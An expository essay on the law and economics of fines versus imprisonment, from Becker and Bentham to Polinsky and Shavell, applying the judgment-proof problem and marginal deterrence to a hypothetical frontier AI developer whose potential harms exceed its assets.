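# Imprisonment for harms too large for corporate fines: the law and economics, from Becker to frontier AI

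## What fines can and cannot deter

Law and economics studies legal rules through the incentives they give people. One branch covers how large penalties should be, whether they should be fines or imprisonment, and how much the state should spend on catching offenders. Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham wrote about these questions in the eighteenth century. After Bentham, economists mostly left them alone until Gary Becker published an influential article in 1968. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) surveys the theory that grew out of his article.

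Much of that theory concerns fines, which work only on offenders who can pay them. A poor person who does serious damage cannot, and neither can a very large company if the damage it might do exceeds its assets. The threat of a fine then gives the company too little reason to be careful, so economists have to consider other penalties, including imprisonment.

### How economists judge a penalty

In this literature, the main purpose of a penalty is to make whoever chooses a risk bear the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million. An owner who bears that $1 million will replace the tank if a sound one costs less than $1 million extra, and keep it otherwise. In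 each case, that is also the best choice for society as a whole.

The owner weighs the expected sanction, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. If the authorities catch every offender, a fine equal to the harm is enough. If they catch one in four, the fine has to be four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell state the general rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, and credit the idea to Bentham.

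A penalty can deter too little or too much. Suppose a firm can either discharge a pollutant, causing $1 million of harm, or pay to haul it to a disposal site. If haulage costs $700,000 and the expected sanction is $500,000, the firm pollutes, and society suffers $1 million of harm to save $700,000. This is underdeterrence, in which a firm takes too little care because the expected sanction is below the expected harm. If haulage instead costs $1.5 million and the expected sanction is $2 million, the firm spends $1.5 million to prevent $1 million of harm. This is overdeterrence, which can also lead a firm to give up a useful line of business.

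Some writers deny that society should count people's gains from harmful acts as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell accept that excluding those gains would support stiffer penalties and perhaps complete deterrence. The objection is stronger for a thief's enjoyment of stolen goods than for a firm's saving on a precaution, since the money saved could buy something else of value.

Underdeterrence is common. Polinsky and Shavell report one estimate that the expected fine for driving drunk was $12.82 in 1986 dollars, against an expected harm of $47.77. Another estimate put monetary sanctions on corporations at 33% of the harm they had caused, although it leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Both estimates are old. A legislature could close gaps like these by raising fines or paying for more enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell also note that fines for corporate breaches of health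 and safety rules are frequently minuscule compared with the companies' assets. For most corporate offences, therefore, fines could rise a good deal. The harder cases are those in which the fine already takes everything the offender owns.

### Liability, and where it stops

Fines go to the state and damages go to victims, but the difference matters little for deterrence, because a firm deciding how careful to be cares about how much it may lose and hardly at all about who receives it. This section therefore covers the rules on when a party must pay either one.

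*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) distinguishes two liability rules. Under strict liability, a party that causes an accident pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a legal standard, called due care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Either rule leads to the right amount of care if the party can pay and the court sets damages equal to the harm and due care at the right level.

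Strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm, while negligence requires it to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the party took. Under negligence, a careful party is also not liable for the accidents that happen anyway, so even careful people engage in risky activities more than they should.

Both rules assume that someone can pay. When a company causes harm, the company owes the debt, and its owners generally do not. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a judgment takes everything the company has, their shares become worthless, but their houses, savings and other investments are protected. Courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a shareholder, which may be a parent company, liable for what the company did.

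A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages or fine for which it is liable. Some lawyers reserve the term for people who own nothing, but the broader sense used in Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, is more useful here because it includes rich companies as well as poor individuals. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. Being liable for $100,000 is no worse for that person than being liable for $30,000, since either takes everything. Shavell made the same point about an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

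### The example firm

A hypothetical firm with $500bn in assets shows how large the resulting gap can be. Its activity has a 1.0% chance of causing $10tn of harm, and spending $10bn on a precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%. These figures are only illustrative. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn.

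Suppose that liability is strict, that the firm is certain to be held liable, and that it judges risks by their average cost.

| | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10tn | $100bn | $20bn | $80bn |
| The firm | $500bn | $5bn | $1bn | $4bn |

The precaution is worth $80bn to society (0.8% of $10tn) and costs $10bn, so the firm ought to buy it. But the firm can lose only its own $500bn, so the precaution saves it just $4bn (0.8% of $500bn), and the firm skips it.

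Raising the fine from $10tn to $50tn would not change the firm's calculation, because the firm has only $500bn to lose. It would buy the precaution only if it stood to lose more than $1.25tn, two and a half times what it owns. Any chance of escaping liability weakens the incentive further. If the courts could trace the harm to the firm only half the time, the correct fine would double to $20tn, while the firm's own saving from the precaution would fall to $2bn.

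A negligence rule narrows the gap a little. If the courts treat the precaution as due care, a firm that buys it escapes liability altogether and saves its whole expected loss of $5bn, instead of the $4bn it saves under strict liability. That is still only half the price of the precaution. Shavell also makes a small correction for any precaution that costs money, because a firm that has spent $10bn on care has only $490bn left to lose. This raises the saving under strict liability from $4bn to about $4.02bn, which is still too little to make the precaution worth buying.

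The firm will also take up activities it should avoid. Suppose the business would earn $6bn if run without the precaution. The firm's expected liability is $5bn, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm to everybody else is $100bn. Shavell distinguishes this problem from that of taking too little care. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

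### Four possible repairs

Where fines fall short, there are four possible remedies: prison for individuals, payment by shareholders, payment by insurers or rival firms, and direct regulation of safety. The rest of this report focuses on prison and compares it with the other three.

Making shareholders pay means lifting limited liability, wholly or partly, so that a judgment against the company can be collected from its owners' other wealth. Shavell's condition for extending liability to more people is that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company usually meets both requirements, but a person with a few hundred shares in a pension account has some assets and almost no control.

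Insurance would replace an unlikely loss that the firm cannot pay with a regular premium that it can. The example firm would not buy full cover voluntarily, since 95% of the premium would go towards losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims, but the law could require it to. If an insurer could pay out $10tn, which is a generous assumption, a fair premium would be $100bn without the precaution and $20bn with it, so the firm would spend $10bn on the precaution to save $80bn. This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the firm loses even the weak incentive it had before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about insurance requirements in general. He also considers barring firms with too few assets from an activity, and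 warns that this can exclude some that ought to take part. After buying the precaution, the example firm could easily pay the remaining $20bn of expected harm, but a rule requiring $10tn in assets would exclude it.

Rival firms could take the insurer's place. Friedman's proposal covers frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would jointly cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. He expects this to give them a reason to watch one another, and they are better placed than most insurers to understand what they see.

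Direct regulation penalizes the missing precaution without waiting for harm, which can make fines workable again. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the owner of the chemical tank might be able to pay a $1 million penalty for using it, but not $10 million after it has ruptured. For the example firm, the corresponding penalty for leaving out the precaution is $80bn, the expected harm that the omission adds. The firm can pay that, and will spend $10bn on the precaution to avoid it. Even if inspectors caught the omission only 16% of the time, the correct fine would be $500bn, exactly what the firm has.

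The case for regulation in these numbers depends on the regulator knowing which precaution is missing and what it is worth. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four factors that decide between liability and regulation: the difference in knowledge between authorities and private parties, the chance that an injurer cannot pay, the chance that nobody sues, and administrative cost. Regulation suits a firm with little money and well-understood hazards, but works poorly when only the firm's own engineers understand the hazards. A frontier AI developer that could cause $10tn of harm may be both unable to pay and hard to regulate. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found formally that neither method is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulation also does not solve the problem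 of excessive activity, because a firm that has obeyed the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains.

Prison takes away a person's liberty, which a bankrupt company's creditors cannot do. Shavell observed in 1986 that people who would be careless with only their assets at stake might take care for fear of imprisonment. Ordinary criminal law already relies on this. Theft and robbery do substantial harm and often go undetected, so a fine large enough to deter them would exceed what most offenders own. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American survey in which almost half of jail inmates had earned less than $600 in the month before their arrest. The example firm's assets are worth 5% of the harm it might do, so fines have much the same limits in deterring it as in deterring a thief without savings.

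The analogy is limited because a thief makes his own decisions, while a company's decisions are made by the people inside it. A corporation cannot be jailed, so the threat has to fall on particular people, and it works only if they can get the $10bn spent. Prison also has a ceiling, since no sentence can take more than the rest of a person's life. A fine transfers money and destroys almost nothing, whereas a prison term harms the prisoner and costs the state money without compensating anyone. Economists therefore turn to prison only when fines have reached their limit.

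## Why economists put fines before prison, 1968–1987

Becker's article gave the economic preference for fines its modern form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated every breach of a rule, from murder to a traffic violation, as a source of costs, and looked for the kind and amount of punishment that would keep those costs as low as possible. He counted the damage that offences do, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments themselves. In symbols, the total loss is

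L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is spending on police and courts, which depends on O and on p, the probability that an offence ends in conviction. Becker measured the punishment f by its cost to the offender in money. The coefficient b converts that cost into the cost to society.

Fines and prison differ in the value of b. A $1,000 fine costs the offender $1,000 and gives everyone else $1,000, so apart from the expense of collecting it, b is about zero. For prison, b is greater than one because the prisoner loses earnings and liberty that nobody else receives, and taxpayers also pay for guards, buildings and food. Becker estimated that the United States spent about $1 billion on prisons, probation and parole in 1965, not counting the value of the offenders' lost time.

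This comparison requires a money equivalent for a prison term, which is the sum a person would pay to avoid it. Becker based it on the prisoner's lost earnings and the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. It is generally higher for people who could earn more outside prison.

Becker saw two other advantages in fines. They compensate victims, while a prison term leaves victims uncompensated and makes them help pay for the prison. Fines also require courts to know less. A court has to know the harm and the cost of enforcement to set either penalty, but to set a prison term it also has to know how strongly offenders respond to longer terms, because only the offences a term prevents can justify its cost.

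Becker adopted Bentham's rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, and added the cost of enforcement. Suppose an offence does $10,000 of harm, the state always catches the offender, and catching him costs $2,000. The right fine is $12,000. Anyone who still commits the offence must gain more than $12,000 from it, and his fine covers both the harm and the cost of catching him.

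Becker accepted that this fails for people who cannot pay: "fines cannot be relied on exclusively whenever the harm exceeds the resources of offenders." Prison or some other punishment then has to make up the difference. He recommended letting offenders pay by instalments, so that fines could draw on their future income and fewer of them would go to prison. For the example firm, instalments would help only if the $500bn did not already include the value of its future profits.

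Becker argued that if courts fined people for the full harm they did whenever they could pay, most of criminal law would become a branch of accident law, and an act would be a crime only if the person responsible could not compensate for it. For cartels too, once fines equalled the harm done, he saw no point in imprisoning anyone or breaking up the companies. Under this definition of crime, a firm with $500bn that did $10tn of harm would have committed one.

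### The swap argument

Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, described an outpouring of economic work on criminal law after Becker, some of it comparing fines with imprisonment. Posner himself had argued for fines over prison in white-collar cases. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, gave a formal proof of the preference for fines that takes only a few lines.

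In their model, everyone starts with wealth y and has an opportunity to do something that harms others by an amount e. The gain from doing it, g, varies from person to person, and each person knows his own gain before he decides. Their example is a taxpayer who considers lying about his income and whose gain depends on how badly he needs money for medical care. The authorities catch a fraction p of offenders, and a higher p costs more. They can impose a fine f, which cannot exceed y, and a prison term of length x. Each unit of prison time has a money equivalent of α for the prisoner and costs the public β. A person who is neutral towards risk offends if

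g > p(f + αx)

that is, if his gain exceeds the expected sanction. Social welfare is the gains of those who offend, less the harm they do, less the cost of catching them, less the cost of imprisoning them. That last cost is (α + β)x for each offender caught. Fines do not appear among the costs, because what the offender loses someone else receives. They matter only through their effect on who offends.

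Suppose a court sentences an offender to prison while he still has money left. The court could shorten the term slightly and raise the fine by the money equivalent of the time removed. The total penalty would be as unpleasant as before, so nobody would change his mind about offending. The number of offences, the harm and the cost of policing would stay the same, while the cost of prison would fall. The court can repeat this swap until the offender has no money left or no time to serve. It should therefore raise the fine to the offender's entire wealth before adding any prison time.

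For example, suppose an offender has $170,000 and would pay $20,000 to avoid each month in prison, and each month costs the state $5,000. For him, a $50,000 fine and 12 months in prison is as bad as losing $290,000. A $170,000 fine and six months in prison is equally bad for him, but it saves the state $30,000 in prison costs.

| | Fine | Prison | Burden on the offender | Cost of prison to the state |
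|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | $50,000 | 12 months | $290,000 | $60,000 |
| After the swap | $170,000 | 6 months | $290,000 | $30,000 |

The public collects another $120,000 and saves $30,000 on prison, so it is $150,000 better off, and the offender is no worse off.

The argument for exhausting the fine before using prison does not require anyone to weigh the offender's interests against the public's, since the offender is indifferent between the larger fine and the prison time it replaces. The argument also holds when people dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell expected fines in that case to be lower and the chance of detection higher, because a large fine that falls on a few unlucky people is a burden in itself. But if the court uses any prison at all, it should still exhaust the fine first. Someone who dislikes risk feels the loss of his last dollars most, so each of those dollars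 can replace more prison time.

A separate argument for high fines is that they reduce the need for police. A $100,000 fine with a 20% chance of detection has the same expected value as a $200,000 fine with a 10% chance, but the second policy needs fewer officers. Polinsky and Shavell showed that when people are risk-neutral, the optimal policy sets the fine equal to their whole wealth and lowers the chance of detection until the expected fine is somewhat below the harm. A little underdeterrence is worth accepting because it saves on police, and the people on the margin gain nearly as much from the act as it harms others. Unlike the swap argument, this one weakens when people are risk-averse.

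The proof depends on assumptions about punishment. Polinsky and Shavell treated fines as costless, though they acknowledged that this is not strictly true. They assumed that the court knows the offender's wealth and how bad prison would be for him, that he alone bears the fine, and that prison serves only to deter. They also ignored the limit on how long a person can be imprisoned. Each assumption fails in some cases, and several fit companies poorly.

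It is hard to measure how much money an offender would give up to avoid prison. *Hard Labor in the Lab* (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018) studied deterrence by nonmonetary sanctions in laboratory experiments. Experiments can compare how people respond to losing money and to other unpleasant consequences, but researchers cannot confine subjects for years, so the money equivalent of a long sentence remains largely a matter of judgement.

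### When prison is worth adding

Emptying the offender's pockets does not settle whether prison should follow. A longer term prevents some offences, and it also increases the punishment of everyone who offends anyway. In their later survey, Polinsky and Shavell give the condition for the first unit of prison time when the authorities catch every offender:

(harm − wealth) × (offences prevented) > (money equivalent of the unit + its cost to the state) × (offenders who remain)

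If the fine takes everything a person owns, someone whom a short prison term would just deter must gain about as much from the offence as he owns. Deterring him prevents the harm but gives up that gain, so the left side subtracts his wealth from the harm.

Suppose that 200 people each commit an offence that does $400,000 of harm, and each loses his entire $100,000 in fines. A month in prison is as bad for each of them as losing another $20,000, and it costs the state $5,000. If the threat of one month deterred ten of them, society would gain about $3 million, after subtracting what those ten would have gained from the offence. Punishing the other 190 would cost $4.75 million, so prison would not be worthwhile. If the same threat deterred twenty people, the gain would be about $6 million and the cost $4.5 million, and prison would be worthwhile. The break-even point is about sixteen people.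 The decision therefore depends on how offenders respond, which Becker thought courts would not need to know if they used fines.

Deciding how far to extend a prison term beyond the first month is a similar problem. In a note to the 1984 article, the economist Robert Cooter suggested asking whether a longer term raises or lowers the total time that all prisoners serve. If 100 people are serving five years each, they serve 500 years in total. If a sixth year cuts the number of offenders to 90, the total rises to 540, and the best penalty is below the harm. If it cuts the number to 80, the total falls to 480, and the best penalty is above the harm. So the ideal prison term may deter too little or too much, whereas the ideal fine in the basic model always deters slightly too little.

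Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, restated the swap argument and asked which features of an act make prison necessary. He listed the offender's assets, his chance of escaping punishment, the gain he expects, and the probability and size of the harm. The first three determine whether a fine can deter him at all. If he expects to gain $50,000 and has a 10% chance of being fined, only a fine above $500,000 will deter him, and if he owns less than that, no fine will. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American arrest rate of 13.8% for burglary in the 1990s, so a fine would have to be more than seven times the burglar's gain to deter him.

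The probability and size of the harm determine whether deterrence is worth the expense of prison. A poor person who parks illegally may also be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter him, but the harm is too small to justify that expense.

The example firm scores high on all of Shavell's criteria. It saves $10bn by leaving out the precaution, which adds $80bn of expected harm. It usually pays nothing, because usually nothing goes wrong, and only a loss of $1.25tn, far more than it owns, would deter it. This is a strong case for some sanction other than a fine on the firm after the event, but it leaves open whether prison would work on the people who run the firm.

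The cost of prison also affects what the law should punish. Strict liability penalizes careful people too, which is harmless if they are fined but wasteful if they are imprisoned. Polinsky and Shavell therefore favour punishing only people at fault when the penalty is prison. If the threat is large enough and the standard is clear, everyone meets the standard and nobody goes to prison, so the threat costs nothing. In their basic model, adding the threat of prison is then always worthwhile when fines are too small to secure compliance, and the calculation about the 200 offenders no longer applies.

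Suppose the example firm's chief executive faces prison whenever the catastrophe happens. Buying the precaution cuts his chance of prison from 1.0% to 0.2%. If the law instead imprisons him only when the firm skipped the precaution, buying it cuts his chance from 1.0% to zero. This fault rule gives him a stronger reason to buy the precaution and spares him a sentence for an accident he did his best to prevent.

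In *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1987) argued that because sanctions such as imprisonment are costly, a good system should impose them rarely. With perfect information, courts would never need to impose them, since the threat would deter everyone who could be deterred. Real courts make mistakes, so some people do go to prison, and a state that relies on the threat has to accept that cost. Because the threat can deter people without being carried out, a small number of prisoners doesn't show that it is useless.

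### Offenders who hide their money

Under the fines-first rule, a court should take all of an offender's money before imprisoning him, which is difficult if the court cannot find the money. Polinsky and Shavell mention hoarded cash, transfers to relatives or related companies, and offshore accounts. One answer is to audit people who plead poverty and fine those who lie. By the usual logic, the fine for lying should equal the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. If the court audits one plea in four, a person who hides money to avoid a $1 million fine should be fined $4 million if an audit catches him.

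Sometimes even an audit cannot uncover an offender's wealth. Polinsky's *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* (2006; working paper, August 2004) studies this case with two groups, one richer than the other. The court cannot tell which group an offender belongs to, so any rich offender can claim to be poor.

Polinsky found that a court's inability to observe offenders' wealth does harm only in some circumstances. It does harm when the court would have used fines alone had it known everyone's wealth, because it can no longer fine the rich more. Threatening prison for anyone who does not pay may then be worthwhile. Suppose the fine is $300,000, the alternative is four years in prison, and a rich offender would pay $100,000 to avoid each year. He pays the fine, because avoiding prison is worth $400,000 to him. The poor offender cannot pay and serves the four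 years. Society pays to imprison him so that the rich offender will not pretend to be poor, which is efficient in the model but hard to defend to the poor offender.

If the court would have used fines and prison together anyway, offenders' ability to hide wealth does no harm. Suppose an offender with $50,000 is sentenced to a $50,000 fine and three years in prison, while one with $300,000 is sentenced to a $300,000 fine and no prison. If a year in prison is as bad for the rich offender as losing $100,000, pretending to be poor would cost him the equivalent of $350,000, so he prefers to reveal his wealth and pay the fine. The combined penalty is naturally heavier for the poor, because deterring a poor offender saves the state a longer prison term, which justifies deterring him more strongly.

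In both cases, prison makes the fine collectable. This matters for company executives because they can put money out of reach more easily than most offenders.

### The firm's purse and the executive's

The 1984 model has one offender with one stock of wealth. When a company causes harm, the firm and the person who made the decision each have their own wealth, and a fine on either is a transfer, so the swap argument applies to both. Imprisoning an executive who could still pay a larger fine wastes resources, as it would with any other offender.

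Suppose that the example firm's chief executive has $1bn of his own outside the firm and would pay $50m to avoid each year in prison, though a constant amount per year is doubtful for long terms. A $500m fine would then deter him as well as a ten-year sentence, at no cost to society. If deterring him takes a penalty equivalent to $1.25bn, the court should take his $1bn and add five years in prison.

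Including his fortune raises the amount fines can collect by only 0.01% of the harm. It matters because the money is his own and he may be able to decide whether the firm buys the precaution. A 0.8-point higher chance of losing $1bn costs him $8m on average, and the five years add another $2m. Whether that $10m is enough depends on how much of the $10bn precaution he pays for himself, through his shares and bonus.

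Many executives would have little personal wealth left by the time the court sought to fine them. A founder may hold almost all his wealth in his company's shares, which become worthless when the judgment takes everything the company has. The court would then turn to prison sooner than his wealth at the time of his decision suggests.

A company can also undo a fine on its executive by agreeing in advance to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell note that an employer and an employee can shift fines between themselves by contract, but a firm cannot serve a prison sentence for its employee. This is often a good reason for prison in ordinary corporate cases, but a weaker one after a catastrophe, because a promise to pay from a firm that has lost everything is worth little unless the firm has put the money where creditors cannot take it.

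The fines-first rule also supports fining the failure to take a precaution, while the firm and the individuals responsible can still pay. If the fine were the firm's entire $500bn, even a 2% chance of discovery would cost it $10bn on average, as much as the precaution. On this reasoning, prison is needed for omissions that inspectors would almost never notice or whose danger they would not understand.

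### Objections to putting fines first

In 1968, Becker discussed the complaint that fines let people buy the right to break the law. He answered that every punishment is a price. If the penalty for stealing a car is six months in jail, the price of a stolen car is six months, and money is a more convenient unit. This is a good reply to people who think of punishment as deterrence, but it will not persuade those who believe that a prison sentence condemns an act in a way that a fine does not. Becker's framework does not account for that difference.

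The more serious complaint is that when fines come first, a rich offender can pay and avoid prison, while a poor one is imprisoned for the same offense. Becker did not deny this. He compared the poor offender to a debtor whose creditors never agreed to lend, and pointed out that markets already treat people this way, since a rich man can buy a car that a poor man would be jailed for taking. He added that the poor offender need not suffer more. Because prison is expensive, the best term for someone who cannot pay has a money equivalent below the fine that a richer person would owe.

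Becker conceded that actual law often failed this test, so his defence does not cover the system he thought the United States had. In 1965, New York allowed up to a year in jail or a fine of up to $1,000 for the more serious class of misdemeanour, which values a year of someone's life at $1,000. He also cited a study in which about half of the people convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines.

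Becker also held that fines should depend on the harm, not on the offender's income. David Friedman (1981), not the Friedman who proposed shared liability for AI developers, concluded that for many crimes the efficient punishment, measured in dollars, should vary with income, although he found it harder than he had expected to tell whether the rich should pay more or less. Polinsky and Shavell (1984) reached a firmer answer for a system that uses only fines. If the poor cannot pay enough to be deterred properly, the rich should pay more than the poor, because raising their fine improves deterrence and costs nothing. Becker's rule holds only when everyone can afford the full fine.

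The result was less clear for prison alone. A given term is equivalent to a larger sum of money for a rich person, so a shorter one can deter him equally well. But that also makes prison a cheaper deterrent per rich offender, which can justify using more of it, so the sentence for the rich could be shorter or longer. Becker also noted that because prison costs high earners, such as executives, more, they have more reason to spend on lawyers, appeals and even bribes to avoid it. The threat may therefore be weaker in practice than the statutory sentence would imply.

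Fines can also distort the state's incentives. An authority that gains revenue from every conviction has a motive to convict, while one that must pay for each prisoner has a reason to hold back. The swap argument leaves this out because it treats the revenue as a pure benefit. Polinsky and Shavell raise a related problem about corrupt officials, in which rewards for reporting violations discourage bribery but also tempt officials to frame innocent people. The usual reply is to pay the money to victims or into general revenue, so that it doesn't go to whoever brings the case. That addresses the prosecutor's incentive better than the government's, especially when the defendant has $500bn.

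Fairness can also be a reason to imprison executives. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a fine on a firm often falls on shareholders and customers who are not considered responsible, and that people may care whether the responsible individuals are punished. Fining the executive personally before resorting to prison answers part of this objection. But if the public thinks the person who took the risk deserves prison, replacing the prison term with a fine leaves some people dissatisfied, because they value the prison term itself. Polinsky and Shavell treat such preferences as part of welfare, so a court would have to weigh them against the expense of imprisonment.

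Prison also keeps dangerous people out of circulation, which a fine cannot do. A burglar who is fined instead of imprisoned remains free to burgle. This advantage of prison matters less for executives, because they do harm through the positions they hold. Dismissing a chief executive, or barring the firm from the dangerous activity, would remove the danger without the cost of imprisonment.

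## Penalties that must still rise with the harm, 1970–1994

If high fines let the state spend less on police, it seems to do best by setting the highest possible penalty for every offence and catching very few offenders, yet real legal systems punish murder more heavily than shoplifting. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, described this as a conundrum that had troubled the field since Becker's article.

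One good reason for penalties to rise with the harm is that people who have decided to break the law can often choose how much harm to do. If a small offence already carries the maximum penalty, the law gives them no reason to avoid a larger offence. The incentive to choose the less harmful act is called marginal deterrence.

### From Beccaria to Stigler

The idea is much older than the name. Thomas More wrote in *Utopia* (1516), in a passage quoted on the Freakonomics blog, that it is absurd and dangerous to punish theft and murder alike, since a thief who risks the same penalty for both has a reason to kill. Beccaria wrote in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, in the 1760s, that if two unequal crimes bring equal punishment, nothing deters people from the greater one whenever it offers a greater advantage. That condition matters because most thieves have nothing to gain from murder. The penalty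 for murder affects a thief's choice only when killing would bring some advantage, such as silencing a witness.

Bentham split the idea into two rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). When someone is choosing between two offences, the punishment for the greater must be enough to make him prefer the lesser, as with a robber deciding whether to kill. Once he has settled on an offence, the punishment should still give him a motive to refrain from each further part of the harm, as with a burglar already in the house deciding how much to take.

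Both rules assume that offenders compare penalties. Bentham rejected the objection that people moved by passion do not calculate. He replied that everyone calculates, some more exactly than others, and that people do so most when money is their motive. If he was right, graded penalties should work better on companies than on people who act in anger.

George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, introduced the term "marginal deterrence". Becker had justified limits on punishment by counting offenders' gains as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that society placed any value on gains from murder, rape or arson. He argued instead that punishments should be limited because heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to avoid large ones. He wrote that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence". If the state executes people for minor assault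 as well as for murder, an assailant loses nothing by killing. If it cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000.

Stigler also argued that, for the schedule to be right, the expected punishment must rise at least as fast as the offender's gain. A thief who takes $5,000 instead of $5 gains another $4,995. If he has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty for the larger theft must be harsher by the equivalent of about $50,000. Stigler added that the state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, so the probability of punishment can rise along with its severity.

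### What the enforcer can vary

An enforcer can therefore create marginal deterrence by raising either the penalty or the chance of detection for more harmful offences. The second method requires specific enforcement, in which the state sets the chance of detection separately for each offence. Under general enforcement, the same spending determines the chance of catching several kinds of offender. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police officer at the roadside, who may notice littering, speeding and drivers running red lights.

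Shavell (1989), in *Specific versus General Enforcement of Law*, found that if all enforcement is specific, extreme penalties are optimal for every offence under a wide range of assumptions. If all enforcement is general, penalties should be low for minor offences, rise with the harm, and reach the maximum only for the most harmful offences.

Suppose that everyone owns $100,000 and the police catch 20% of offenders of every kind. A lesser offence does $5,000 of harm and a greater one $50,000. The right fine for the lesser offence is $25,000. For the greater one it would be $250,000, which nobody can pay, so the court takes $100,000 and the expected fine is only $20,000. The state could raise the fine for the lesser offence to $100,000 and cut detection to 5%, which would keep its expected fine at $5,000 and save money on police. But under general enforcement, that cut would also reduce the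 expected fine for the greater offence from $20,000 to $5,000.

This argument would hold even if each person could commit only one kind of offence. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell 1992) considers people who can choose between offences. Suppose someone would gain $10,000 from the lesser offence and $26,000 from the greater, and the expected fines are $5,000 and $20,000. He comes out $5,000 ahead with the lesser and $6,000 ahead with the greater, so he commits the greater. If the court cuts the fine for the lesser offence to $15,000, its expected fine falls to $3,000 and he comes out $7,000 ahead with it, so he switches. Society is $29,000 better off, because his choice now produces a net benefit of $5,000 instead of a net loss of $24,000.

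The smaller fine also tempts some people who would otherwise have obeyed the law. Anyone who gains between $3,000 and $5,000 from the lesser offence now commits it, with a net loss to society of up to $2,000 per offence. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a small cut is still worthwhile in this model because the first people it tempts gain almost as much as others lose, while some of the people it draws away from the greater offence were doing far more harm than they gained.

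Under specific enforcement, the state can produce the same incentives without a smaller fine:

| | Lesser offence ($5,000 of harm) | Greater offence ($50,000 of harm) |
|---|---|---|
| General enforcement, people can commit only one kind of offence | $25,000 fine, 20% chance: $5,000 expected | $100,000 fine, 20% chance: $20,000 expected |
| General enforcement, people can choose between offences | $15,000 fine, 20% chance: $3,000 expected | $100,000 fine, 20% chance: $20,000 expected |
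| Specific enforcement, people can choose between offences | $100,000 fine, 3% chance: $3,000 expected | $100,000 fine, 20% chance: $20,000 expected |

Shavell concluded that penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among offences, but only if the chance of detection is the same for all of them. If enforcement is specific to each offence, the best penalties are equal, and a higher chance of detection deters the more harmful offences. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police force that spends more on finding kidnappers who kill their victims than on finding those who do not.

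Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, replaced the two offences with a continuous scale, such as the amount of a pollutant that a firm releases. The authorities monitor every level of the activity at the same rate, but they can prosecute and punish different levels at different rates. Mookherjee and Png found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does with each step up the scale, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise by more or less than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. Lighter penalties for minor acts give people who will break the rules anyway a reason to keep their violations small.

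Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, raise two difficulties with graded penalties. If the authorities can vary their monitoring, the old argument for maximum penalties still holds, as in the last row of the table. Mild penalties for lesser offences also encourage more of them. Bond and Hagerty nevertheless defend graded penalties on the ground that inspectorates and police forces cannot hire staff at short notice. In their model, an authority can investigate only one of two potential offenders, so if both commit the same offence, each has a 50% chance of escaping. Widespread crime therefore makes further crime safer. In such a crime wave, graded penalties always help, because some leniency towards moderate offences makes severe ones less attractive. When crime is low, leniency often does more harm than good.

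*Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) tested the theory on 50 years of sentences given to American prison inmates. It found that steeper penalties went with less severe crimes, as the theory predicts. The finding is only an association, and people in state prisons may respond to penalties differently from companies and their managers.

### Harms beyond the firm's assets

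If the expected penalty equals the harm at every level, marginal deterrence follows automatically. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a polluter pays $100 for dumping one gallon and $500 for dumping five, exactly the harm in each case. For the example firm, this works only up to $500bn, after which the penalty stops rising while the harm can grow to twenty times that amount. Fine ceilings in AI statutes can stop the penalty from rising at much lower levels of harm.

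Suppose an accident has already done $500bn of harm and the firm could spend $2bn to keep it from reaching $10tn. The spending would prevent $9.5tn of harm but save the firm nothing, since it owes everything it has in either case. Its shareholders would not lose by the spending either, because the $2bn would otherwise go to the victims. Since the owners have no money at stake, the decision depends on the managers' consciences and any penalties they face personally.

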